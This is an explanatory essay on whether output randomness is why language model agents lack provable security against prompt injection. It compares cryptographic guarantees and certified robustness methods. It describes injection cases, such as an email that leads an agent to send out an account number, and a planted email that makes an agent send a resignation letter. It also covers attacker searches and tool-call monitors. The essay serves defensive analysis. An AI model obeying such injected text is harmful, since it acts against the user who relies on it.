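# Is Randomness the Reason Language Model Agents Resist Security Guarantees?

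## What makes an agent's output random, and what would a security guarantee say?

A language model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads text and produces more text, the program turns that output into an action such as a web search or an email, and the result goes back to the model. Companies use agents for tasks such as writing code and answering customers. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text that the user only wanted it to read. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that this weakness may never have a complete fix. A complete fix would amount to a security guarantee, which is a proved statement that a particular bad event cannot happen, or has at most a stated probability, whatever input an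 attacker chooses.

One common explanation for the lack of guarantees is that the model's output is random. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) applies this explanation to security components built from probabilistic models, arguing that a patient attacker will always find a way past them. Other accounts combine several causes. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), which deals with agents that query databases, blames prompt injection in a single sentence on the model's opacity, its probabilistic behaviour and the lack of a boundary between code and data. These are different properties, and removing one may leave the others unchanged. The first step in distinguishing them is to find where in the system the randomness arises.

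### From text to probabilities and back to text

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for likelier continuations. The computation is a long chain of matrix products and similar operations, none of which draws a random number. Some training methods do inject randomness, but standard practice is to switch this off once the model is in use, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run.

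So the model proper is a fixed function. Its input is a text and its output is a probability distribution over what comes next. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, describe it in the same way, although they argue strongly for keeping randomness in generation: the weights do not change after training, so the same text always yields the same distribution. (Real hardware adds small rounding differences, called numerical nondeterminism, which can remain even without sampling.)

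Randomness comes in at the next step, decoding, where a separate procedure picks a token. The scores first become probabilities through the formula

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

where z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. Take a toy vocabulary of two tokens with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.389 and 2.718, which sum to 10.107, and the probabilities come out at 0.731 and 0.269. At T = 0.5 the division doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the probabilities sharpen to 0.881 and 0.119. A temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.622 and 0.378. Greedy decoding does away with the draw and always takes the likeliest token, so the two probabilities are in effect 1 and 0. People often call this "temperature zero". The formula itself breaks down there, since it would divide by zero, and Hydari and Iqbal note that software which offers the setting usually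 treats it as a special case.

When the decoder samples, a pseudo-random number generator gives it a number between 0 and 1. In the toy example at T = 1, any number below 0.731 selects the first token and any other number selects the second. The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the process repeats until the output ends. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that outputs vary because of how the decoder uses the distribution, while the model stays the same.

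A single draw can greatly affect a run, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer support agent about to write a tool call. A different token at one position can lead the agent to escalate the case to a human instead of looking up the order. From then on, the agent takes different actions and reads different results in the two runs, which probably end differently.

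### The agent loop and prompt injection

In Hydari and Iqbal's description, an agent keeps a state consisting of the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. In each round, the program builds a text from this state, passes it to the model and parses the output into an action. A tool carries out the action, and the program adds the result to the state. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the same process as a growing conversation of prompts and responses. The model's distribution for each response depends on all the text before it, including the tools' results.

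*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task does not need. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the account number to an outside website. If the model follows the instruction, the agent makes a web request containing the number, and the attacker reads it from the request. The attacker only had to send an email, without breaking into Alice's machine or account.

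The instruction can work because the model receives Alice's request and the attacker's email in the same form. Chat systems label messages by role, with one label for the developer's standing instructions and another for the user's messages, but software called a chat template then writes them all out as one sequence of tokens, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Agents do the same with tool results. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary programs, which have isolated interfaces for different inputs. An agent holds everything in a single context memory. Only separators mark where one source stops and another starts, and the model receives these as tokens too.

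The network's internals don't restore the distinction between instructions and data either. A conventional model represents each token with a single embedding, a list of numbers, and uses the same one whether the token belongs to an instruction or to a quoted document. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes giving each token two embeddings for this reason, cites earlier experiments in which none of the tested models separated instructions from data reliably. David C compares the problem to SQL injection, an attack that affected databases for years, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Parameterised queries solved it by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the engine can never interpret the data as a command. In a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", with no separate channel for data.

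That explains why prompt injection is possible, but not fully why nobody can rule it out. A compiler also reads commands and quoted text from one stream of characters, and it separates them without error because it applies a simple rule that its developers wrote down. A language model might in principle have learned an equally strict rule, but no one can show that it has, and the proposed explanations for this differ.

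### What a guarantee would have to say

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, a note on simulating a coin toss with a language model, uses a device that makes the question precise. Simmons takes the random number generator out of the sampler and treats its output as one more input. The sampler then becomes a deterministic function of two things, the distribution and a number r between 0 and 1, and it returns the next token. Doing this for every token of a run, and writing r for the whole list of draws, turns the agent's behaviour into

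M(x, r)

where x is the input. For an agent, x covers everything that enters the run: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and every email, web page and tool result. The attacker writes some part of x. If the attacker can react to what the agent does, x has to stand for the attacker's whole strategy, meaning a rule for what to write at each point.

Writing the system this way loses nothing. Hydari and Iqbal state the same result for a single model call, whose output is determined once the weights, the context, the decoding procedure, the numerical environment and the state of the random number generator are fixed. Garby and colleagues proved a version for whole agent programs. Their interpreter is deterministic and takes the model's responses from an "oracle". Sampling an oracle at random and then running the interpreter gives exactly the distribution of results that their probabilistic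 definition of the language specifies.

A guarantee also needs a definition of the bad event, which is hard to write. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what objective it serves. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when its user is free. This assistant violates the strictest classical standard, noninterference, which requires that secret or untrusted data cannot influence what it must not influence. What an outsider receives depends on the user's private calendar, but disclosing that information is the assistant's job. If a message made the same assistant send out a password reset code, which no meeting request would make it do, most people would call that a breach. Once someone has settled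 on a definition, so that for every x and r the run M(x, r) either contains the bad event or does not, three quite different promises are possible.

1. For every x and every r, the bad event does not happen.
2. For every x, the probability of the bad event over the random draws r is at most some small number ε.
3. For inputs drawn from a test distribution, the bad event is rare on average.

Under the first promise, security must hold even if the attacker picks the outcomes of the random draws. In Dongol's analysis, the attacker decides which content the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it, and the security verdict must hold regardless. A random model needs no separate treatment as long as its choices do not depend on the secrets or on the responses of the monitor that checks its tool calls, because the attacker could have chosen any behaviour the draws produce. *AgentCrypt*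 (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes an adversary that can effectively control the model's outputs, and it relies on a deterministic layer of encryption around the model to protect private data.

The second promise allows failures on unlucky draws, but its error bound must hold for every input. Randomised algorithms elsewhere in computer science carry promises of this form, where the probability comes only from the algorithm's own coin flips. The attacker must not know the draws when choosing x, because only the first promise is useful against an attacker who can predict r. The bound ε must also be small enough for the number of attempts the attacker can make. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability ε, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Over a hundred attempts, that is 63 per cent if ε is 1 per cent, and about one in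 ten million if ε is one in a billion.

The third promise is the kind that benchmarks support. A research team collects attacks, runs them against the agent and reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the bad event. This rate can be weak evidence even about averages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a category of harm with a true rate of one in 10,000. A clean run of AdvBench, a standard set of about 520 harmful requests, supports only the claim that the rate is below one in 174, at 95 per cent confidence. Many evaluations also neglect r. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), they often sample a single output per input, and even the hundreds of samples that some studies draw are probably too few to reveal rare misbehaviour.

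For security, though, the main defect is in the test distribution, and more samples would not fix it. Suppose an agent leaks its user's data on one email in a billion. A test on 10,000 emails drawn at random has about one chance in 100,000 of including such an email, but an attacker who has found one will send it. The average error rate therefore tells a company a good deal about accidents but much less about attackers, who search for the worst input. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves the general point that a completely deterministic safety monitor can have an arbitrarily small average error and still fail with certainty against an attacker who targets that error. *The Same Zero* (2026) makes a practical version of the point with experiments on a small agent. A simple, common defence, consisting of a hardened prompt and a keyword filter, had the same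 attack success rate of zero as structural defences, but the guarantees behind those results were opposite.

This is why a security guarantee has to begin with "for every x", and making the agent deterministic doesn't remove that requirement from either promise. If an operator fixes the random draws at some value r0, the agent becomes a function of x alone. The words "and every r" then drop out of the first promise. The second promise becomes equivalent to the first, because the probability of the bad event for a given x is now either 0 or 1, and any bound below 1 forces it to be 0.

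Fixing the draws does not necessarily make failures rarer either. Suppose each email in a large malicious set has a 1 per cent chance of causing a leak. If the operator picks r0 at random and keeps it, then on average 1 per cent of those emails will cause a leak on every run and the other 99 per cent never will. Whether a leak occurs now depends only on the email, so an attacker who finds one of the bad emails has an attack that works every time. Greedy decoding differs slightly because it always picks the most likely token. In the two-token example, it prevents the harmful tool call at that step if the call begins with the second token (probability 0.269 at T = 1), but makes the call certain if it begins with the first.

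### Four candidate causes

One possible reason why guarantees are missing is sampling randomness, the variation from drawing each token at random from the model's probabilities. The three competing explanations all concern x.

Input sensitivity means that small or meaningless changes in the input cause large changes in the output. Joshi and colleagues report that models that look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt fail with substantial probability once someone paraphrases the prompt, reorders it or adds noise. A test on one email is therefore not dependable evidence of how a model will handle similar emails.

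Opacity is the lack of any known way to determine from a network's weights what it will do. A developer may have all the weights and still be unable to say whether any email would trigger the harmful tool call, whereas a compiler's author can answer the comparable question from the grammar.

The last candidate is the unbounded input space, a range of possible inputs too large to enumerate or test. David C warns against filters that block known attack phrases, because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of 20 tokens, and most emails are longer than that. They are counting outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to inputs. A machine that had checked a trillion sequences per second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^29 of them.

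Two questions help to decide how well each property explains the missing guarantee. The first is whether any system has the property and still carries a guarantee. If one does, the property does not rule out guarantees by itself. The second is whether removing only that property restores a guarantee. If it doesn't, there must be another obstacle. The property may still be an obstacle too, because an agent can have several at once, and removing one of them would not be enough. But a property is a poor explanation for the missing guarantee if other systems have it and still carry guarantees, and removing it from the agent does not restore one.

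A security guarantee may cover the whole agent and not just the model, as when a monitor outside the model checks each tool call and refuses some of them. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure under the definition in that work, so anyone who claims that an agent is secure has to check separately that it can still do its task.

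## Who says randomness is the obstacle, and what do they claim?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, gives a prominent version of the randomness explanation. OWASP (2024) ranks prompt injection first in the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications and writes that it is unclear whether any foolproof method of prevention exists, given the "stochastic [random] influence at the heart of the way models work".

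In that sentence, OWASP calls prevention uncertain, not impossible, and doesn't explain how randomness interferes with it. It then lists seven countermeasures, including filtering inputs and outputs, giving the application as few privileges as possible, marking untrusted content and asking a human to approve risky actions. None of them is to lower the temperature, although that would be an easy and obvious step if random draws let attacks through. OWASP was probably describing what anyone can promise, not how attacks work.

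OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP now advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, reports that, according to the new entry, there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query. This explanation is about instructions and data, much like David C's.

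### Randomness as one cause among several

Google's account gives randomness a larger role, but mostly in explaining accidents. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) write that models can be unpredictable because their "non-deterministic nature" means the same input does not always lead to the same behaviour. An agent's planning is probabilistic, and therefore "inherently unpredictable" and prone to errors of interpretation. But they write that current models are susceptible to prompt injection because they do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt, such as the user's instructions and outside text. Planning in repeated rounds makes both problems worse, since each round is another chance for faulty logic or for malicious data to hijack the agent.

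Díaz and colleagues describe an agent that does harm with no attacker present. A user asks it to email "Mike" about a project, and it picks the wrong contact. Randomness is a natural explanation for this kind of accident, since a random draw might well decide between two plausible Mikes. But the reason they give for why companies cannot rely on the model's own judgement for security is that the model is susceptible to manipulation.

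*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article by an engineer at Liberis on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, combines the two causes in one passage. Its main claim is that models cannot reliably tell content from instructions. An agent may label outside text as information only, but nothing guarantees that the label will work. The engineer then calls the model's matching "random and non-deterministic" and says that the model will sometimes see an instruction and act on it, especially if an attacker has written the text to avoid detection.

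In the notation M(x, r), "sometimes" could mean that the same email x succeeds on some draws r and fails on others, or that some emails succeed while similar ones fail. Only the first is randomness. The remark about careful wording concerns x, because the attacker writes the email but doesn't control the draws. A model at temperature zero could also obey some injected instructions and ignore others, and someone who tried several would probably describe it in the same words.

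Commenters gave the US government a similar mixture of causes in March 2026, after the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on agent security. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 of the comments for the Tech Policy Institute. Commenters treated agents as a new category of system, usually because they combine non-deterministic reasoning with delegated authority, persistent memory and autonomous action at machine speed. Several, including the AI company Perplexity, wanted at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. Perplexity's filing, published as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, draws on running agents for millions of users. The evidence Wallsten and Lam report for distrusting the model concerns attacks rather than randomness,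 with two think tanks citing adaptive attacks that get past defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

NIST published its own summary in May 2026 as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). In the abstract, Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They do not attribute the threats to randomness or to any other single cause there.

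### Arguments that start from probability

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, go further than the guidance documents and try to prove that there is no guarantee. They describe the agent's environment as a set of states, some of which violate the security rules. The language model chooses actions, and each action changes the state deterministically. They argue that the model's runs are highly non-deterministic because the model is continuous and probabilistic. Proving that training alone makes the agent secure would require proving that the agent can never reach a state that violates the rules. They conclude that under attack it can always reach one, "given the undecidability of continuous model behavior".

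This conclusion does not follow. A question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case. Some agents may still be unable to reach a forbidden state, even though no general method can determine this for every agent. Undecidability does not depend on randomness either. Alan Turing's original theorem, which Wu and colleagues cite as a foundation for their approach, concerns deterministic machines.

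The temperature formula supports a better argument of this kind because it gives every token a probability above zero. In a vocabulary of two tokens whose scores differ by 20, the less likely token still has a probability of about two in a billion at T = 1. Under plain sampling, any tool call the model could write therefore has some chance of appearing, whatever the input, so no guarantee about the model alone can hold for every sample. Greedy decoding removes this particular obstacle.

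However, the argument does not rule out a guarantee that the bad event has at most some small probability ε. It also does not apply to an agent with a reliable monitor, which is what Wu and colleagues themselves propose. Their monitor sits outside the model and rejects forbidden actions regardless of what the model outputs, without making the model any less random.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, accept non-deterministic reasoning as a feature of agents and don't treat it as ruling out guarantees. They define a guarantee as a bound on the probability that a property holds, rather than a deterministic proof. They propose three layers, which check whether a plan fits the user's intent and the applicable policies, whether the agent has authority to act in the current environment, and whether the action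 stays safe while the agent carries it out. If each layer's property holds with probability 0.99, all three hold together with probability at least 0.97, because the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the three failure probabilities, 0.03.

### Two meanings of "deterministic guarantee"

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) contains the sentence "The nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees challenging". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. A reader could easily take the sentence to mean that random models cannot be secured.

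But a "deterministic guarantee" could mean either a guarantee that always holds, rather than only with some probability, or a guarantee about a deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input.

A random system can have a guarantee that always holds. Isaac Van Doren's *Nondeterminism's not the problem* describes a hypothetical compiler that chooses at random which of the processor's registers will store each value. Compiling a program twice would almost certainly produce different machine code, but both versions would do what the source code specifies. In the design by Bensalem and colleagues, by contrast, the layer that decides whether the agent may act in the current environment gives a deterministic yes or no, but its guarantee is only probabilistic because it has to cover a whole population of inputs. The probability comes from variation in those inputs, so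 the guarantee offers little protection against an attacker who can choose them.

OpenAI almost certainly means a guarantee that always holds. It attributes the difficulty of providing one to the "effectively unbounded surface area" of emails, attachments, shared documents and web pages where the agent may encounter hostile instructions. It also compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody expects to eliminate. It never gives the randomness of the agent's output as a reason for the difficulty.

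OpenAI's main example is also about inputs. The company trained an automated attacker to search for text that makes an agent misbehave. The attacker proposes a malicious text, receives a simulation of how the agent would respond, and revises the text before committing to it. This search produced an email that was planted in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

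The word "deterministic" also causes confusion in discussions of remedies. Google, David C and many of the NIST commenters recommend "deterministic" controls. David C explains the term as meaning "non-LLM", which is closer to what matters, because an ordinary program enforces a rule that its developers wrote down and can inspect. A program that blocks every payment above a limit would be just as strict if it gave each refusal a random reference number.

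### The opposing diagnosis

David C attributes the problem to the missing boundary between instructions and data, not to randomness. The post describes a model as predicting the most likely next token, which taken literally is greedy decoding and involves no random sampling. It compares prompt injection to a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without privileges gets a program to misuse the privileges it has. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable". On this view, detecting attacks, training the model to prioritise instructions and labelling the data are all attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

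The resulting advice to developers is to assume that an attacker whose text reaches the model can use every tool the model has, to restrict those tools with ordinary code, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable. David C also finds attractive the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, so an agent reading email from strangers would have no access to sensitive tools. The advice does not include lowering the temperature, which would make the model's output less random.

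Security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan reach a similar diagnosis in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*. They write that models process sequences of tokens, but "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". They argue that each proposed fix gives attackers something new to exploit. If developers use delimiters to mark untrusted text, attackers can include the same delimiters. If the model ranks instructions by priority, attackers can claim the highest priority, and adding a second model gives them a second target. An agent's memory makes recovery harder, because summarizing a conversation preserves any injection in it, while deleting the memory also loses useful context. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, made the same basic argument at a 2026 conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

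These arguments apply equally at every temperature, but they don't explain why compilers don't have the same problem. Van Doren's explanation is that programming languages have semantics and prompts do not. The 892-page Java Language Specification defines what a Java program will do, so if a program behaves otherwise, the Java tools have a bug that someone can fix. No comparable document defines what a model must do with a prompt. For prompt injection, this means that no specification determines which words in an email count as an instruction.

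Van Doren writes about generated code, not security, and offers only a small demonstration. In two runs of a short script, a model repeated its one-sentence story at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, but not under ordinary sampling. Van Doren asserts that a deterministic model would still cause "all the typical issues" in programming, but the script does not test this. The conclusion that determinism is "completely irrelevant" goes too far if it extends to testing, because repeatable output could be useful there even without a specification.

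### Three claims to test separately

The people who blame randomness are making at least three different claims, and any of these could be true without the others.

One claim is that randomness makes attacks succeed. The article on Fowler's site suggests this, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* does too in its patient-attacker argument. If so, attacks should fail much more often when the same agent uses greedy decoding. A fair test would measure attack success rates at several temperatures and let the attacker adapt to each one, because changing the decoding may change which attacks work as well as how many.

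Another claim is that randomness makes proof impossible. OWASP's sentence reads most naturally this way, and Wu and colleagues argue for it explicitly. A single system with random outputs and a proved guarantee would refute the general claim. A narrower version holds that randomness is what prevents proofs about language models in particular. Supporting that version would require removing the randomness from a model and showing that a proof then becomes possible.

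The remaining claim is that randomness makes testing unreliable. This follows from the point by Díaz and colleagues that behaviour isn't always repeatable. If an email causes a leak on 1 per cent of runs, a single test will miss it 99 times in 100, and a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. With a fully deterministic agent, one run per email is enough. How much this helps depends on whether a tester can learn anything about the next email from the result for one.

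## Can a system with random outputs carry a security guarantee?

Cryptographers have built many random systems with proved guarantees, so the general claim that randomness makes proof impossible is false. But there is one good argument for it, based on the temperature formula.

### Every string has some probability

Because the exponential of a finite score is never zero, the formula gives every token a positive probability at any temperature above zero. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

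P(t_1, ..., t_L | x) = p(t_1 | x) × p(t_2 | x, t_1) × ... × p(t_L | x, t_1, ..., t_(L−1))

and a product of positive numbers is positive. No harmful tool call is therefore impossible for the bare model, whatever its input. More training doesn't help, because training only moves the scores, and they stay finite.

The argument is sound, but it rules out only a guarantee that the bad event has zero probability. It sets a lower bound on that probability, and the bound can be extremely low. If a tool call has 30 tokens and each has a probability of one in a billion, the whole call has a probability of 10^-270. An operator who knew that no input could raise the probability above that level would have nothing to worry about, but the operator has no such upper bound. Some email might raise each of the 30 probabilities to 0.99, and the call would then appear 74 per cent of the time. Knowing that the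 probability is never zero doesn't help determine whether such an email exists.

(Real software departs slightly from the formula. In 32-bit arithmetic the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to zero, so a token whose score is that far behind the leader cannot appear. This is no protection, since the attacker's text affects the scores.)

### Setting a probability to exactly zero

Many operators don't sample from the full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The decoder then sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales those of the tokens it kept. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and p = 0.9, top-p sampling removes the third token and raises the others to 0.667 and 0.333. The output is still random, but some strings are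 now impossible. However, this truncation removes tokens that are unlikely in the current context, which includes the attacker's email. If the email makes the harmful token the most likely one, truncation keeps it and may remove the harmless alternatives.

Grammar-constrained decoding lets the developer choose where the zeros go. The developer writes a grammar, a formal rule for which outputs are allowed. Before each draw, an ordinary program works out which tokens could still lead to an allowed output and replaces every other score with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. Suppose an agent is about to name a tool, and the scores for "read", "send" and "delete" are 2, 1 and 3. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665, so deletion is the likeliest choice. If the grammar contains no delete tool, the decoder uses only the other two scores, and the probabilities become 0.731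 and 0.269. The draw between "read" and "send" is still random, but "delete" cannot come up for any email x or any draws r. This is an absolute guarantee about a system that goes on sampling. (The grammar has to ban the word and not just one token, because a vocabulary usually offers several ways to spell the same word.)

Developers can enforce more complex rules this way. Bensalem and colleagues describe Agent-C, in which a logic solver enforces rules about the order of events while the model generates text. For example, a rule might require an agent to check a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Agent-C followed its rules in every case on benchmarks for retail and airline agents.

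However, such bans cannot express intent. A grammar can restrict the email tool to addresses in the user's contacts, but it cannot distinguish a message the user wanted from one that an attacker's text prompted, because the two may be identical character for character. A grammar can also forbid the digits of Alice's account number in the body of an email, but the model could convey the number in another form, and a grammar that blocked every such form would leave very little that an email could contain. Greedy decoding would not ease any of these limits. Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal intentions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem.

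### Proofs that depend on random draws

In grammar-constrained decoding the guarantee holds despite the randomness. Elsewhere the random draws are part of the proof.

Encryption software needs large prime numbers and commonly checks candidates with the Miller-Rabin test. To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd, and picks a random base a between 1 and n − 1. It computes a^d and then squares the result repeatedly, up to a^(2^(s−1) × d), keeping only the remainder on division by n each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither is true, n is certainly composite. An odd composite number can also pass, but for at most a quarter of the bases. The probability that it passes k rounds with independently chosen bases is therefore at most 4^-k, or about 8 × 10^-25 for k = 40.

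This bound holds for every n, including one supplied by an attacker who knows the whole algorithm. An attacker who made a trillion attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of getting a composite number accepted.

A programmer could make the test deterministic by always using the base 2, but the composite number 2047 (23 × 89) would then pass every time. For any longer fixed list of bases, there are also composite numbers that pass every round. Fixing the bases makes the test's behaviour repeatable but loses the guarantee. A programmer who wants certainty about primes without randomness can use a fully proved deterministic test, though these are slower.

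Public-key encryption requires randomness. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined semantic security, which requires that an attacker with realistic computing power learn essentially nothing about a message from its encrypted form, apart from its length. In an equivalent definition, the attacker names two messages of equal length, the defender encrypts one chosen at random, and the attacker guesses which. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time.

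An attacker can always win this game against a deterministic public-key scheme by encrypting both messages with the published key and comparing the results with what the defender sent. If the message is a vote for one of two candidates, the attacker can read it without breaking the key. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme draws fresh random numbers for each encryption, so one message has a vast number of possible encrypted forms. The security proof relies on the unproven assumption that a particular problem in number theory is hard, but this gap has nothing to do with the random draws.

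Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people, also requires randomness. Under this standard, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor. Suppose a survey asks a sensitive yes-or-no question. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. People whose true answer is yes will say yes with probability 3/4, and the others with probability 1/4, so the factor is 3. A deterministic procedure cannot meet this standard unless it ignores the data. If changing one record changed its output, the probability of the new output would go from 0 to 1, which is impossible by multiplying 0 by a fixed factor.

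### Randomized smoothing

Differential privacy also led to a guarantee for neural networks. Image classifiers can fail on adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Randomized smoothing is a way to prove that no alteration below a certain size will change the classifier's answer. The earliest proofs used inequalities from differential privacy and understated that size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) found the exact bound.

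The method turns an ordinary classifier f into a new classifier g. It adds random noise to every pixel of an image x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and passes the noisy image to f. The answer g(x) is the class that f returns most often over all possible noise. Call this class A and its probability p_A. If the runner-up has probability 1 − p_A, then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

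R = σ × Φ^-1(p_A)

from x. Here Φ^-1 is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and distance means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ^-1(p_A) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1 allows an attacker to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

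The proof works because the noisy versions of two similar images overlap. If the attacker moves the image by a distance D, its noisy versions also move by D, and p_A can fall only by a limited amount. Cohen and colleagues identify the worst possible f for a given p_A. Its boundary between the classes is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's move, and the probability of class A after the move is Φ(Φ^-1(p_A) − D/σ). In the example, a move of 1.0 lowers this probability from 0.99 to 0.63, so A is still the most likely class. A move of 1.2 lowers it to 0.47, and A may not be. Because the radius is calculated for the worst case, it is valid for any f. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand f's weights, and f may itself be random.

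Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so a program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A. They capped the chance of certifying too large a radius at 0.1 per cent. If the lower bound did not exceed one half, the program gave no answer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, certifying one image took 110 seconds. The best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified on 49 per cent of test images, and the best for a radius of 3 on 12 per cent.

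The classifier g is not itself random, since its definition averages over all the noise. *Stochastic Security* (2020) makes this observation about random transformations in general and argues that fair tests should target the average. But an operator cannot run g itself and instead runs the sampling program, whose output is random. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every image, this program has at most a small, chosen probability of returning a class other than g's.

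### From images to text

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of noise has no direct equivalent in text, because tokens come from a fixed list with nothing halfway between two of them. Researchers hide or delete random words instead.

A small calculation shows why the resulting certificates cover so little. Suppose a classifier sees only 10 randomly chosen words of a 100-word email, and an attacker has replaced d of the 100. Whenever none of the replaced words is among the visible 10, the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen in the original. The share of votes for any class can therefore shift by at most the probability that at least one replaced word is visible,

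1 − C(100 − d, 10) / C(100, 10)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n. This comes to 0.10 for one replaced word, 0.48 for six and 0.53 for seven. If there are two classes, the winner is safe as long as the shift is smaller than its lead over one half. Even a classifier that gave the same answer for every possible choice of 10 words would lose its certificate at the seventh replacement. Showing fewer words would extend the certificate, but the classifier would make more mistakes.

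*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, and its certificates cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements. On Yelp reviews, which average 134 words, the better of its two methods covered about one edit on average. Its best result was on spam detection, where it covered about 12 edits for emails averaging 228 words, and accuracy fell only from 98.0 to 96.9 per cent. The median certificate for those emails covered about 10^72 texts. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are more than 10^1,000 texts of that length, and a spammer who writes an email from scratch can use any of them.

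*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certified answers from ChatGPT-3.5 without access to its weights. The method hides random words and fills the gaps with similar ones. On average, the certificates covered 1.6 replaced words for judging the sentiment of short film-review extracts, 3.5 for sorting news stories by topic, and 1.2 for solving school mathematics problems. These figures apply to a shortened input, made up of the words a language model picked as most important, so they do not directly limit the effect of changes to the full text. The proof also appears to require that the words filling the gaps depend only on the words left visible, but the method chooses synonyms of the hidden ones.

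All of these systems choose from a few classes or give a short answer, while an agent writes long texts and tool calls. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that the standard method is defined for classification, not text generation, and that it needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. It extends the method to models that take both images and text, but its certificates cover only changes to the image.

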